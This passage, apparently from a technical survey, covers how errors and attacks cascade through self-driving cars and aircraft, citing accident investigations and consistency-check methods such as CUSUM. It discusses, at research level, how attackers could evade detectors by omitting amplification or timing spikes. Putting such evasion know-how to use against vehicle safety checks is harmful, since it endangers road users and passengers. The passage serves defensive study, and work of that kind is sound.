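In the junction simulations described earlier, Nascimento and colleagues also inserted errors after perception. When the probability of an error was 1 or 5 per cent, the odds of a collision did not differ significantly from normal. At 50 per cent, the odds were 8.5 times normal, although about nine in ten crossings still ended safely. Part of the reason for the result at low probabilities is that, at 1 per cent, nearly all the runs meant to test permanent errors contained no error.

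Tests on physical vehicles are a useful check on simulation. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, attacked small robot cars that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each trial had five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack, with ten trials per attack. The researchers measured how far the steering value moved from its normal average, in the software's own units:

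| Attack | Average change in steering |
|---|---|
| Replacing the steering output | 0.72 |
| Altering the camera image's pixels | 0.42 |
| Projecting false lane lines onto the track | 0.27 |
| Delaying or dropping camera frames | Below 0.1 |

These cars had one camera and no sensor fusion. A neural network chose a target point in each image, and a simple controller steered towards it, so an error in the network's output affected the steering almost directly. Only the attack that projected lane lines required no access to the car's software.

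Dropped frames probably had little effect because the vehicle was moving slowly. The attack cut the frame rate by about three-quarters from the normal 30 frames a second. At that reduced rate, a robot car moving at 2 metres per second would travel 27 centimetres between frames, while a car at 30 mph would travel 1.8 metres.

### False data from other vehicles

In collaborative perception, cars share sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one of the participating cars and makes a real vehicle nearby appear slightly out of place.

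The attacker shifts the vehicle by no more than half a metre per frame, which keeps the change below the thresholds of most existing defences. On recorded drives, these shifts built up to about 1.4 metres of tracking error, which the predictor enlarged to an average error of 3 to 5 metres along the forecast path. This is the route through tracking and prediction described in the previous section.

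The researchers then tested the attack in closed-loop simulation, with detection, tracking, prediction and cruise control all running. On 9 of 12 clear roads, the car braked because a vehicle in the next lane appeared to be moving into its path. The attack cut the car's speed by an average of 11.7 kilometres an hour, or about half, within a second. In another ten runs, the attacker made a stopped vehicle that partly blocked the lane appear to be outside it, and the car braked late in four. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 kilometres an hour with a tenth of a second left before a collision.

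Zhang, Zhang and Mao also built a defence that checks the shared data around each object that could affect the car's safety, instead of averaging over the whole scene. It flagged the attack in all 22 closed-loop runs. At a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, it caught 58 to 84 per cent of attacks in simulated recordings but only about half in recordings from real roads.

The defence relies heavily on detecting the amplification that an attacker uses to make false data outweigh data from honest cars. Without that amplification, the defence caught only 9 to 15 per cent of attacks on single frames in the simulated recordings, while the attack still moved the object close to the intended position in 42 to 68 per cent of cases. An attacker who knew about the defence could skip the amplification, succeeding less often but becoming much harder to detect.

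*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, November 2026) tested a much wider range of false messages. In the simulation, 1,870 vehicles broadcast their position, speed and other details, and 374 of them were attackers. Another 150 vehicles adjusted their speed in response to the messages they received. The researchers grouped 76 kinds of attack into nine sets and ran each set separately, then all nine together.

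Every set produced speed commands based on false messages. In one case, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 metres per second, and the vehicle behind accelerated and hit it two seconds later. False messages also affected vehicles indirectly. One vehicle moved off because of a false message and then truthfully reported its own movement, which led another vehicle to move off. A check on the second message alone would have found nothing wrong.

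The number of collisions changed much less consistently. There were 66 without an attack, 105 with false reports of speed and motion, and 66 with all the attacks combined. Flooding the network with messages produced the most transmissions but only 65 collisions. The researchers ran each case once. If collisions were independent random events, two runs without an attack would typically differ by about 11 collisions, so only the increase to 105 clearly stands out.

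The combined run may look mild because it divided the same attackers among all 76 kinds of attack. If they were divided evenly, only about 34 of the 374 attackers sent false reports of speed and motion. The collision count also leaves out near misses. Encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision rose from 794 without attacks to 859 in the combined run.

These figures describe unusually exposed vehicles. The researchers turned off message security, although an attacker with valid credentials could send false data even with it on. They also disabled the simulator's safe-speed check on the 150 vehicles whenever a command was active. A real car's own sensors might have overridden some of the commands.

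### Sensor fusion and production cars

Several of these experiments left out sensor fusion, which Zhang and colleagues' survey treats as one of the main barriers an error has to pass. The car in the stop-sign experiment and the robot cars relied on cameras, while the safety-controller study used only LiDAR. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing camera detections with LiDAR could make it harder for an attack to affect the whole car. They don't consider this a complete defence, because other researchers have made objects that both sensors miss.

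None of these tests used a production car running its manufacturer's driving software. Wang and colleagues say that studying commercial systems such as Tesla's is important future work. Of the software tested, Openpilot comes closest, since owners could install it in certain Honda, Acura and Toyota models. But Rubaiyat and colleagues ran it on a computer, using simulated car and radar data and recorded road images. A manufacturer's tracker, braking limits and undisclosed safeguards could make its cars more or less vulnerable than the simulated ones.

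## What did cascades in real vehicles, aircraft and rockets look like?

Accident investigations cover what laboratory tests leave out, because investigators can recover data from a complete system and trace the crash back to the first error. The rocket, the airliner and the two self-driving cars described here failed by accident. Only the last case, false satellite-navigation signals, involves deliberate interference.

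### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its flight computer relied on an inertial reference unit to work out which way the rocket was pointing and how fast it was moving. The rocket carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside as a backup.

The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a calculation that had no use in flight. Before lift-off, each inertial reference unit ran software to align its measurements with gravity and true north. On the earlier Ariane 4, engineers let this software keep running for a while so that a late hold in the countdown wouldn't force them to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. The feature had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need it, but the project kept the software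 unchanged, so the alignment software ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off.

One value in this software depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software converted it from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the value became too large to convert. Counting from the start of the main engine's ignition sequence, about seven seconds before lift-off, the failure went as follows:

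- At 36.7 seconds, the conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut down.
- About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit failed in the same way. It sent out diagnostic data, which the flight computer processed as flight data.
- The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not happened.
- At 39 seconds, air pressure tore the rocket apart and set off its self-destruct system.

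The hardware of both units was healthy. This was a common-cause failure, because both ran software with the same design error.

The software detected the failed conversion, but the rocket was lost because the specification required a unit to report any such error and then stop its processor. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, judging that those values could not grow too large.

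The flight computer also failed to reject the diagnostic data. Rejecting it might have delayed the break-up, but the Board concluded that the mission was lost once both units had stopped, because nothing else on board could supply the rocket's attitude.

Engineers could have found the problem on the ground. They had run many closed-loop simulations of the flight, but used a software model instead of the real inertial units, partly because they considered the units already proven. Nobody had tested the units on Ariane 5's trajectory either, because the specification didn't include that trajectory. When investigators ran the units' software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

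The Board recommended that no sensor be allowed to stop sending its best available data. In *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency committed to switching off the alignment software after lift-off and preventing faults from shutting down the processor.

### Qantas flight 72

In the Qantas accident, a faulty unit kept sending data, and the flight computers acted on it. On 7 October 2008, the aircraft, an Airbus A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. It had three units that measured its motion and the air around it. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *In-flight upset* (2011), one of these units began sending occasional wrong values for every measurement it supplied.

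The most dangerous errors affected the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing loses lift if this angle becomes too large, so the flight computers push the nose down to reduce it. The ATSB gives this sequence, in Universal Time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:40:26 | Unit 1 starts sending wrong data |
| 04:40:28 | The autopilot disconnects |
| 04:40:34 | The flight recorder logs an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees, between readings of 2.1 degrees |
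| 04:42:27 | The aircraft pitches down sharply |
| 04:45:08 | It pitches down again, less severely |
| 05:32:08 | It lands at Learmonth, Western Australia |

The first pitch-down threw most of the people not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 people were hurt during the flight, 12 of them seriously.

To filter out false readings like these, the computers compared the angle of attack from all three units 25 times a second. If one unit stayed too far from the middle value for more than a second, the computers ignored its air data for the rest of the flight.

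For most measurements, the computers used the middle of the three values, so a single wild reading had no effect. Airbus avoided this method for angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong by a similar amount, and the computers would reject the correct reading from sensor 1 on the left. The computers instead used the average of sensors 1 and 2. When either of those two differed too much from the middle value, the computers kept using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.

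The flaw was that, at the end of those 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next average without comparing it with the third sensor or applying their usual limit on how quickly the value could change. A single short spike did no harm, but when a second came at exactly that moment, the computers accepted the average of 50.6 and 2.3 degrees, which is about 26 degrees.

Two protective functions responded by moving the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail), one by 4 degrees and the other by 6, which together account for the 10 degrees on the flight recorder. The limit on rapid changes then prolonged the error by letting the false value fall only gradually after the spike ended. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's control stick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

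Another check, which compared the two channels of each flight computer, did trip during the pitch-down. The channels repeated each other's calculations, and they disagreed only because they had sampled the data at slightly different times. Neither had identified the angle as false. The disagreement switched control of the elevators from the first computer to another, which applied the same filter to the same faulty data and was in control during the second pitch-down.

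The filter still stopped most of the errors. The flight recorder sampled the angle only once a second and caught 42 spikes, but the aircraft pitched down only twice. The ATSB knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. The certification rules allowed an event of this severity up to once in ten million flight hours, so the design met the standard despite its flaw.

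Investigators never established what triggered the fault in the unit. They thought outside radio interference unlikely, including from a naval communication station near Learmonth.

The accident also qualifies the advice from the Ariane inquiry. A sensor that keeps sending data is useful only if the systems receiving it can determine how reliable the data is. The Qantas unit marked its motion data as invalid, and the flight computers were built to ignore data marked invalid. But the unit marked most of its air data, including the false angles, as valid.

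### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo with a human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, published what the software had recorded as the car approached her at about 44 mph:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
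|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

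The sensors detected her in good time, and the system reported no sensor fault during the trip. The first error was the wrong label, which led the software to predict the wrong path. Each time the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, as in the earlier label-switching demonstration, so it had no record of her movement across the road. When a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software assumed that the object would follow its lane. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

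Uber's software lacked a check on whether a "new" object had appeared just where an old one had been a moment before. Uber later changed it to keep an object's history when the object's label changes.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency. Avoiding a collision now required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the most that Uber allowed. Uber had programmed the car to wait for one second in such cases, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking and the operator could take over, but the car gave the operator no warning during that second. It then sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gently, but hit the woman at 39 mph. Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only soften a collision.

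If the car had immediately braked as hard as Uber allowed, it would have slowed to roughly 17 mph over the remaining 22 metres. In practice it would have slowed less, because brakes take time to act and Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase. Slowing down would also have given the pedestrian more time to get clear.

Volvo's own emergency braking was also off during automated driving, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors, and its system avoided her in 17. In the other three, the simulated car hit her at under 10 mph.

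The remaining safeguard was the operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until about one second before it.

Uber told investigators that its revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB's account gives Uber's estimate some support, because the car first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact and needed only about 30 metres to stop within Uber's braking limit. The revised software also dropped the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash. Uber moved its radar to another frequency so that Volvo's system could stay on.

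### The Cruise car in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then moved again with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres, according to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) submitted to a California regulator. She survived with severe injuries.

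Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. The Cruise car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the Nissan before the Nissan struck her, according to the IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. The Cruise car slowed slightly just before it hit her. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that she then fell out of view of the car's LiDAR object detection.

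The software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian* lists three errors that Exponent found behind the car's decision to continue: it failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had struck her, and got its own position wrong.

Pulling over is one kind of minimal-risk manoeuvre, the action an automated vehicle takes when it cannot continue its trip. It gets the car out of traffic after a minor side collision. Here collision detection passed the wrong classification to planning, and a manoeuvre meant to reduce danger caused further injury. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise later recalled the software in 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over when it should have stayed still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it.

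Comparing the collision report with the woman's last known position would have been a useful check. The car had been tracking her, and losing sight of her so close to its front did not mean she had moved away. However, Exponent's findings suggest that this check would have been limited, because the position data was partly wrong. A simpler rule would have been for the car to stay put whenever a pedestrian disappears near it at the time of an impact. The car had already stopped, so waiting would have done far less harm than Uber's one-second delay did.

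There is less public evidence about the Cruise crash than about the other accidents. The law firm's report mainly covers what Cruise told regulators, and Koopman (2024), in a study of the crash and its aftermath, notes that the published version of Exponent's analysis is redacted.

### False satellite-navigation signals

Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach an aircraft. Jamming drowns them out with noise, so the receiver usually can't determine its position. Spoofing imitates them, so the receiver may report a false position or time as valid.

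One false satellite signal can mislead several aircraft systems. Satellite receivers provide time as well as position, so spoofing can set an aircraft's clocks wrong. The navigation computer may use the false position to update its position estimate. A terrain-warning system that compares the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map may warn the crew to climb when there is no danger, or fail to warn them of a real mountain. A second receiver gives little protection because it picks up the same false signal.

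The Qantas flight had a check that compared satellite and inertial positions. After the unit failed, the crew received a message that the two disagreed. A disagreement alone doesn't show which source to trust, because the inertial data was wrong in this case but the satellite data would be wrong under spoofing. The faulty unit also reported that both satellite receivers had failed, although the receiver equipment had recorded no fault.

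The number of affected flights is uncertain. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* reports that the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, or about 1,700 a month. It also cites a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. The totals measure different things, since one source of interference can affect many flights and ICAO's count is not limited to spoofing. Even so, the gap is too large to treat either as a precise measure of the risk.

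In June 2026, Oslobođenje's *Nevidljivo elektronsko ratovanje ometa vazdušni saobraćaj* reported that spoofing was becoming more widespread and was confusing pilots. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, from the US government's audit office (GAO), found that spoofing and jamming of air-travel communications had delayed flights and put safety at risk, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) needed to do more. Ryan's *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (2026) adds that the FAA does not continuously monitor for jamming that affects aviation communications. The audit covers communications in general, so it does not measure how often airliners receive false positions.

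Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) describes a medical evacuation plane that crashed into mountains in New Mexico at night, after a military jamming exercise had knocked out its GPS rather than giving it a false position. The order of events makes jamming a plausible contributor but doesn't prove that it caused the crash. The jamming was deliberate, but nothing suggests that the military was targeting this plane.

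### From accidents to attacks

In each of the four accidents, a protective feature did harm because its designers had made a false assumption. Ariane's engineers assumed that if one unit failed, a healthy one would take over. Airbus's engineers assumed that false readings would not recur at the worst moment. Uber assumed that the operator would be attentive during the one-second delay. Cruise's pull-over made sense only if the software had correctly identified the collision. Another check would not necessarily have helped if it had relied on the same assumption.

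These cases cannot show how often such features fail, because investigators rarely write reports about errors that a system corrected. The Qantas flight is a partial exception, since its recorder captured many spikes that did no harm.

These four accidents are also a poor guide to what an attacker could do. The false data came from inside the vehicle each time, so the investigations do not show that an outsider could have caused it. But accidental errors are not designed to look plausible. An angle of attack of 50.6 degrees is absurd for an airliner in level flight, and an attacker might instead choose a value just small enough to pass the filter.

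Airbus's filter was acceptable because two spikes 1.2 seconds apart were extremely rare, but that rarity would not protect against an attacker who could time them. Satellite spoofing lets outsiders feed false data to many aircraft without touching them. We can't tell from the counts how many of those aircraft changed course as a result, or whether anyone intended them to.

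## How does a consistency check tell that two layers disagree?

A consistency check takes two values that should match, converts them to the same form and tests whether they differ by too much. Finding the cause of a conflict takes more information than detecting it, as it did with the warning of conflicting positions on the Qantas flight.

Zhang and colleagues explain in their survey why attacks leave conflicts to find. Many attackers can't control an error precisely or sustain it in every frame, so their false data breaks patterns that real objects follow from one moment to the next. The available checks use different patterns, and a check crosses layers only if its two sources belong to different stages of the chain:

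| What the check compares | Example | Does it cross layers? |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor with another | Obstacles from the LiDAR and obstacles from the camera | No, both come from perception |
| Present with past | An object's label now and its label a few frames ago | No |
| Measurement with a physical model | Measured turning rate and the rate the steering command should produce | Yes, if the prediction starts from a command |
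| Perceived scene with the map | Distance to the lane line in the image and the distance the map implies | Yes, perception and localisation |
| Planned motion with measured motion | The requested path and the path the vehicle followed | Yes, planning and sensing |
| Running software with a trusted copy | A fingerprint of the detector's files and a stored fingerprint | No |

### Checks within one layer

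*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) describes tests that compare lists of obstacles in the Baidu Apollo software. Apollo produces four lists, one each from LiDAR, camera, radar and sensor fusion. There are three tests for each of the six possible pairs of lists.

The first test compares the number of obstacles in each sensor's list, counting only those in the area both sensors can see and within 5 metres of a drivable lane. If the counts differ, at least one list has a missing or false obstacle. The software then matches each obstacle with its nearest counterpart in the other list. The position test fails if any matched pair is at least 2.5 metres apart, and the label test fails if any pair has different labels.

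The object counts can still match if the camera misses a pedestrian and reports a false car elsewhere. The position test would usually fail in this case, because the software would pair the false car with the real pedestrian, but the software would wrongly report a misplaced object.

The same tests can compare successive outputs from one sensor. The software first moves each obstacle by the distance it should have travelled since the last output, usually less than 0.03 seconds earlier. Antonante and colleagues also describe a rule for labels. If a detector gives an object a probability above 0.7 of being a cyclist, that probability must stay above 0.6 for the next five frames. A similar rule for vehicles might have flagged the Uber car's first label change, 5.2 seconds before impact.

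Tsai and colleagues compare running software with a trusted copy on the QCar. The car's computer periodically calculates a SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, of the detector's neural-network weights and settings, and compares it with a fingerprint in protected storage. Changing a single bit of a file would almost certainly change the fingerprint, and sensor noise doesn't affect it, so the check needs no allowance for small differences. But a match shows only that the files are unaltered, so the check would miss a ghost vehicle created by false laser pulses.

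### Checks that cross layers

A physical model predicts what the sensors should measure next. The simplest models use only past measurements, as in the constant-speed forecast described earlier. When the prediction starts from a command, the check compares the control layer with the sensing layer by testing whether the command's predicted effect matches the sensor measurements.

Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, built checks of this kind for drones and ground vehicles. Their ground-vehicle model, known as the bicycle model, treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel. If the front wheels point at an angle δ, the car's centre of mass travels at an angle β to its heading, and the heading changes at a rate ω:

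tan β = *l*ᵣ tan δ / (*l*ᵣ + *l*f)

ω = (*v*/*l*ᵣ) sin β

Here *l*f and *l*ᵣ are the distances from the centre of mass to the front and rear axles. Suppose both are 1.4 metres, the car is travelling at 13.4 metres per second and the controller commands a steering angle of 2 degrees. Then β is about 1 degree, and the car should turn at about 9.6 degrees per second. If the gyroscope measures only 3 degrees per second, the steering may not have reached the commanded angle, or the gyroscope may be wrong. The model may also be wrong, for instance because the tyres are sliding on ice.

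The drone model relates the drone's motion to the speeds of its four rotors. Quinonez and colleagues fit the model's constants, such as mass and resistance to rotation, to recorded data before the check runs. A more accurate model leaves smaller differences between prediction and measurement in normal operation, so the check can use tighter limits.

A comparison of planned and measured motion has to allow for the vehicle's normal delay in following its plan. *Detecting attacks against robotic vehicles* (2018) does this by modelling the control algorithm together with the vehicle's physical properties, so that the model can predict how the vehicle should respond to a requested motion, including the delay. The paper applies this method to eleven vehicles, including drones with four and six rotors and a ground rover. The comparison is most useful for faults in control, actuators and motion sensors,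 since a car that brakes exactly as planned for a nonexistent obstacle would pass.

Comparing a car's estimated position with a map can detect a false position even when the car follows its plan perfectly. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) gives the example of a satellite position that the map shows as water. This water check detects only large errors, because a position half a metre out of lane is still on land.

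Lane markings allow a finer comparison, and *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) considers lane detection as a defence against sideways errors in localisation. Suppose a false position estimate puts the car in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane. By the map, the car's centre should be 1.75 metres from the left-hand line. If the camera measures 0.85 metres, the two values differ by 0.9 metres, and a sideways error of that size is about enough to take a car off a local road. With this comparison, the systems that Shen and colleagues studied would have had a second way to detect that the car was leaving the road.

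### Residuals and thresholds

Most of these comparisons produce a number. The residual *r*(*t*) is the difference between the measured value *y*(*t*) and the value ŷ(*t*) that a model predicted for the same moment:

*r*(*t*) = *y*(*t*) − ŷ(*t*)

A residual is rarely exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The simplest test raises an alarm whenever the size of a single residual, |*r*(*t*)|, exceeds a threshold τ. Apollo's 2.5-metre position test works this way.

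Suppose the noise is normally distributed and independent between samples. With a threshold of two standard deviations, about 5 per cent of healthy samples would raise a false alarm, or roughly one every two seconds at ten samples a second. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations would reduce this to about one every 37 seconds, but the test would then miss some errors that the lower threshold would catch, however long they lasted.

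The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, avoids some of this trade-off by taking earlier residuals into account. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, trace the procedure to the statistician Page. In a common form, the sum starts at zero and changes with every sample:

*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t*−1) + |*r*(*t*)| − *b*)

The test raises an alarm when the sum *S* exceeds the threshold τ, then resets *S* to zero. The constant *b*, called the bias, is the amount of disagreement the test allows in each sample. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) gives each sensor its own bias and threshold, since an error that is typical for one sensor may be abnormal for another.

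Take *b* = 0.5 and τ = 2. A residual of 0.2 would change the sum by −0.3, but the sum cannot fall below zero. A residual of 1.0 adds 0.5:

| Sample | *S* when every residual is 0.2 | *S* when every residual is 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5, alarm |

The fourth sample raises no alarm because the sum equals the threshold but does not exceed it. A single-sample test with the same threshold of 2 would never raise an alarm for residuals of 1.0. The cumulative sum also detects a large error immediately, since one residual of 3.0 takes it from zero to 2.5. A higher threshold delays the alarm for smaller errors.

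The bias must exceed the average size of the residual in normal operation. For normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, that average is about 0.4, so a bias of 0.5 lets the sum drift back towards zero. If the standard deviation were 1.0, the average would be about 0.8, and the sum would grow by roughly 0.3 per sample and exceed 2 after about seven samples, even with nothing wrong. Murguia and Ruths point out that raising the threshold doesn't fix this, because the sum eventually reaches any threshold. Engineers therefore choose the bias first, then set the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

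When a check covers several measurements, Murguia and Ruths combine their residuals into one number, *z* = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*. The matrix Σ describes how much each residual normally varies and how the residuals vary together. With one measurement, *z* is the square of the residual measured in standard deviations. In normal operation *z* averages *m*, the number of measurements, so a cumulative sum of *z* must subtract a bias greater than *m* at each step.

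Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, compare the two tests in a small water-treatment plant. A pump added acid whenever the water became too alkaline, and a model predicted the acidity from the pump commands. The researchers set both tests to a false-alarm probability of 0.01, then made the pump keep running after commands to switch off while reporting that it was off. Only the cumulative sum detected this attack, but both tests detected a cruder one that falsified the acidity readings.

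The Airbus filter described earlier rejected a unit only after more than a second of unbroken disagreement. Such a rule keeps no record of a short spike once it ends. A cumulative sum instead falls by at most *b* with each sample, so repeated spikes can add up.

### From failed checks to a faulty module

When several checks run at once, the combination of passes and failures can show where the problem is. Antonante and colleagues represent this with a diagnostic graph. Some nodes stand for possible faults, such as an obstacle missing from the camera's list, and the others stand for checks. A line connects each check to every fault that could make it fail. They count an output as faulty whenever it is wrong, even if the hardware and software behind it ran as designed.

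The list of results from all the checks is called the syndrome. The basic method looks for the smallest set of faults that would explain it. Suppose LiDAR, camera and radar each report the distance to the car ahead, and three checks compare them in pairs. If one source is wrong, both checks that use it should fail, while the check between the healthy sources passes:

| Faulty source | LiDAR and camera | LiDAR and radar | Camera and radar |
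|---|---|---|---|
| None | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| LiDAR | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Camera | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Radar | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Every row is different, so the syndrome identifies any single fault. The method fails when two sources are faulty at once. If the LiDAR and camera are wrong in the same way, they agree with each other and disagree with the radar. This produces the same syndrome as a faulty radar, so choosing the smallest explanation wrongly identifies the radar, the only healthy source, as faulty. If the LiDAR and camera are wrong in different ways, all three checks fail, and any two of the sources could be at fault.

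With only the LiDAR and camera, there is one comparison. If it fails, either sensor could be wrong, and each explanation requires just one fault. Tightening the threshold or repeating the comparison would not show which sensor is wrong. Both sensors could also be wrong, or the check could have raised a false alarm.

A check on only one of the sources can sometimes show which one is at fault. In their 2020 paper, Antonante and colleagues describe software that detects when a camera image is too dark to use. If the image fails this check and the camera also disagrees with the LiDAR, a camera fault explains both results, while a LiDAR fault explains only the disagreement. If the image is well lit, the camera could still be wrong for another reason.

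Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) use both approaches in *Connected Dependability Cage*. Several neural networks interpret the same scene, and a voter excludes any network whose output deviates too far from the rest. The car also has a simpler detector that fits geometric shapes to LiDAR points. The system chooses between the networks and this detector by testing whether the scene contains objects unlike those in the networks' training data. The researchers stress that a second perception path does not by itself show which path is right.

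Cross-layer checks can supply a third source for localisation. If the LiDAR position and the lane markings agree with each other but not with the satellite position, the satellite position is probably wrong. But LiDAR localisation and the lane comparison may both rely on the same stored map. An error in that map could make them agree on a wrong position, and the check would then treat a correct satellite reading as the error.

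### How many faults can the checks identify?

The three-source example follows a general rule. Suppose each check compares two sources and always fails when exactly one of them is faulty. A system then needs at least 2*k* + 1 sources to identify any *k* simultaneous faults, because the *k* faulty sources may all agree and the healthy ones must outnumber them. It needs three sources to identify one fault and five to identify two, and with only two sources it cannot reliably identify any.

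A consistency check needs the right pattern of tests as well as enough sources. The 2020 paper uses an example from older research on computers that test one another, in which five processors form a ring. Each processor tests the next, and only a healthy processor gives a reliable result. If processors 1 and 2 are both faulty, processor 5 correctly reports that 1 is faulty. But only processor 1 tests processor 2, and its result is unreliable. The syndrome, or set of test results, may therefore be the same as if only processor 1 had failed.

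The ring can therefore identify only one fault, even though five processors are enough to identify two. If each processor also tested the one after next, the ten tests could identify any two faults. In general, to identify up to *k* faults, at least *k* others must test each source, and the tests must be spread widely enough that no group of sources is too isolated.

Antonante and colleagues applied these conditions to an example localisation system with 11 modules, including satellite, LiDAR, camera and inertial processing. Based only on the number of modules, at most five faults could be identified. Only two other modules tested one of the modules, which lowered the limit to two, and the distribution of the tests lowered it to one. A designer can make this calculation before building the car and add checks where the graph is weak.

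Comparisons over time add more connections. For the three modules that ran 100 times a second, the researchers linked three successive moments spanning 0.02 seconds. This raised the number of identifiable faults from one to three. But the larger graph counts each module separately at each moment, so one module that stayed faulty throughout would account for all three faults.

### When the checks themselves are unreliable

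Real checks sometimes miss faults and sometimes raise false alarms. In 2022, Antonante and colleagues therefore also used a probabilistic version of the graph. In their "Noisy-OR" model, each source that a check examines has its own chance of making the check fail. This chance is the detection probability if the source is faulty and the false-alarm probability if it is healthy. The check passes only if none of the sources triggers it:

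P(pass) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Suppose a faulty source triggers a check 90 per cent of the time and a healthy one does so 5 per cent of the time. A comparison of two healthy sources then fails with probability 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. If one source is faulty, the comparison fails about 90 per cent of the time.

Suppose both comparisons involving the LiDAR fail and the comparison of camera and radar passes. The table above attributes this pattern to a LiDAR fault. But if each source is faulty only 1 per cent of the time, and faults and test errors are independent, the probability of a LiDAR fault is about 46 per cent. The probability that nothing is wrong is about 53 per cent, because two false alarms are slightly more likely than a LiDAR fault that triggers both checks. If healthy sources triggered a check only 1 per cent of the time, the probability of a LiDAR fault would rise to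 about 95 per cent. The false-alarm rate of individual checks therefore affects whether the system identifies the faulty module correctly, as well as how often it raises an alarm.

Antonante and colleagues estimate these probabilities from training data and then search for the most likely combination of faults. They also train neural networks to infer the faults directly from the graph.

The Noisy-OR model works poorly when two sources make the same mistake. With the numbers above, it predicts that a comparison fails 99 per cent of the time when both sources are faulty, more often than when only one is. But if a LiDAR and a camera both miss the same pedestrian, they agree and the comparison passes.

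## How well have these checks worked in tests?

Tsai and colleagues tested two of their proposed defences on the QCar. One detector checked for signs that a laser was blinding the car's depth camera, and the other for changes to the perception software's files. They caught most of the laser attack and all of the tampering, but some of the reported figures are inconsistent with each other.

### A blinded depth camera

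The researchers aimed a wide-beam laser at the depth camera and recorded when the laser switched on or off. The car logged its data at the same rate and from the same starting time, so they could label every sample as normal or attacked. This produced 88,976 samples, about half of each kind. They trained seven standard classifiers on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this five times so that each fifth was used once for testing.

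The best classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It flagged 89.4 per cent of the attacked samples (a recall of 0.894), and about one in five of its alarms was false (a precision of 0.801).

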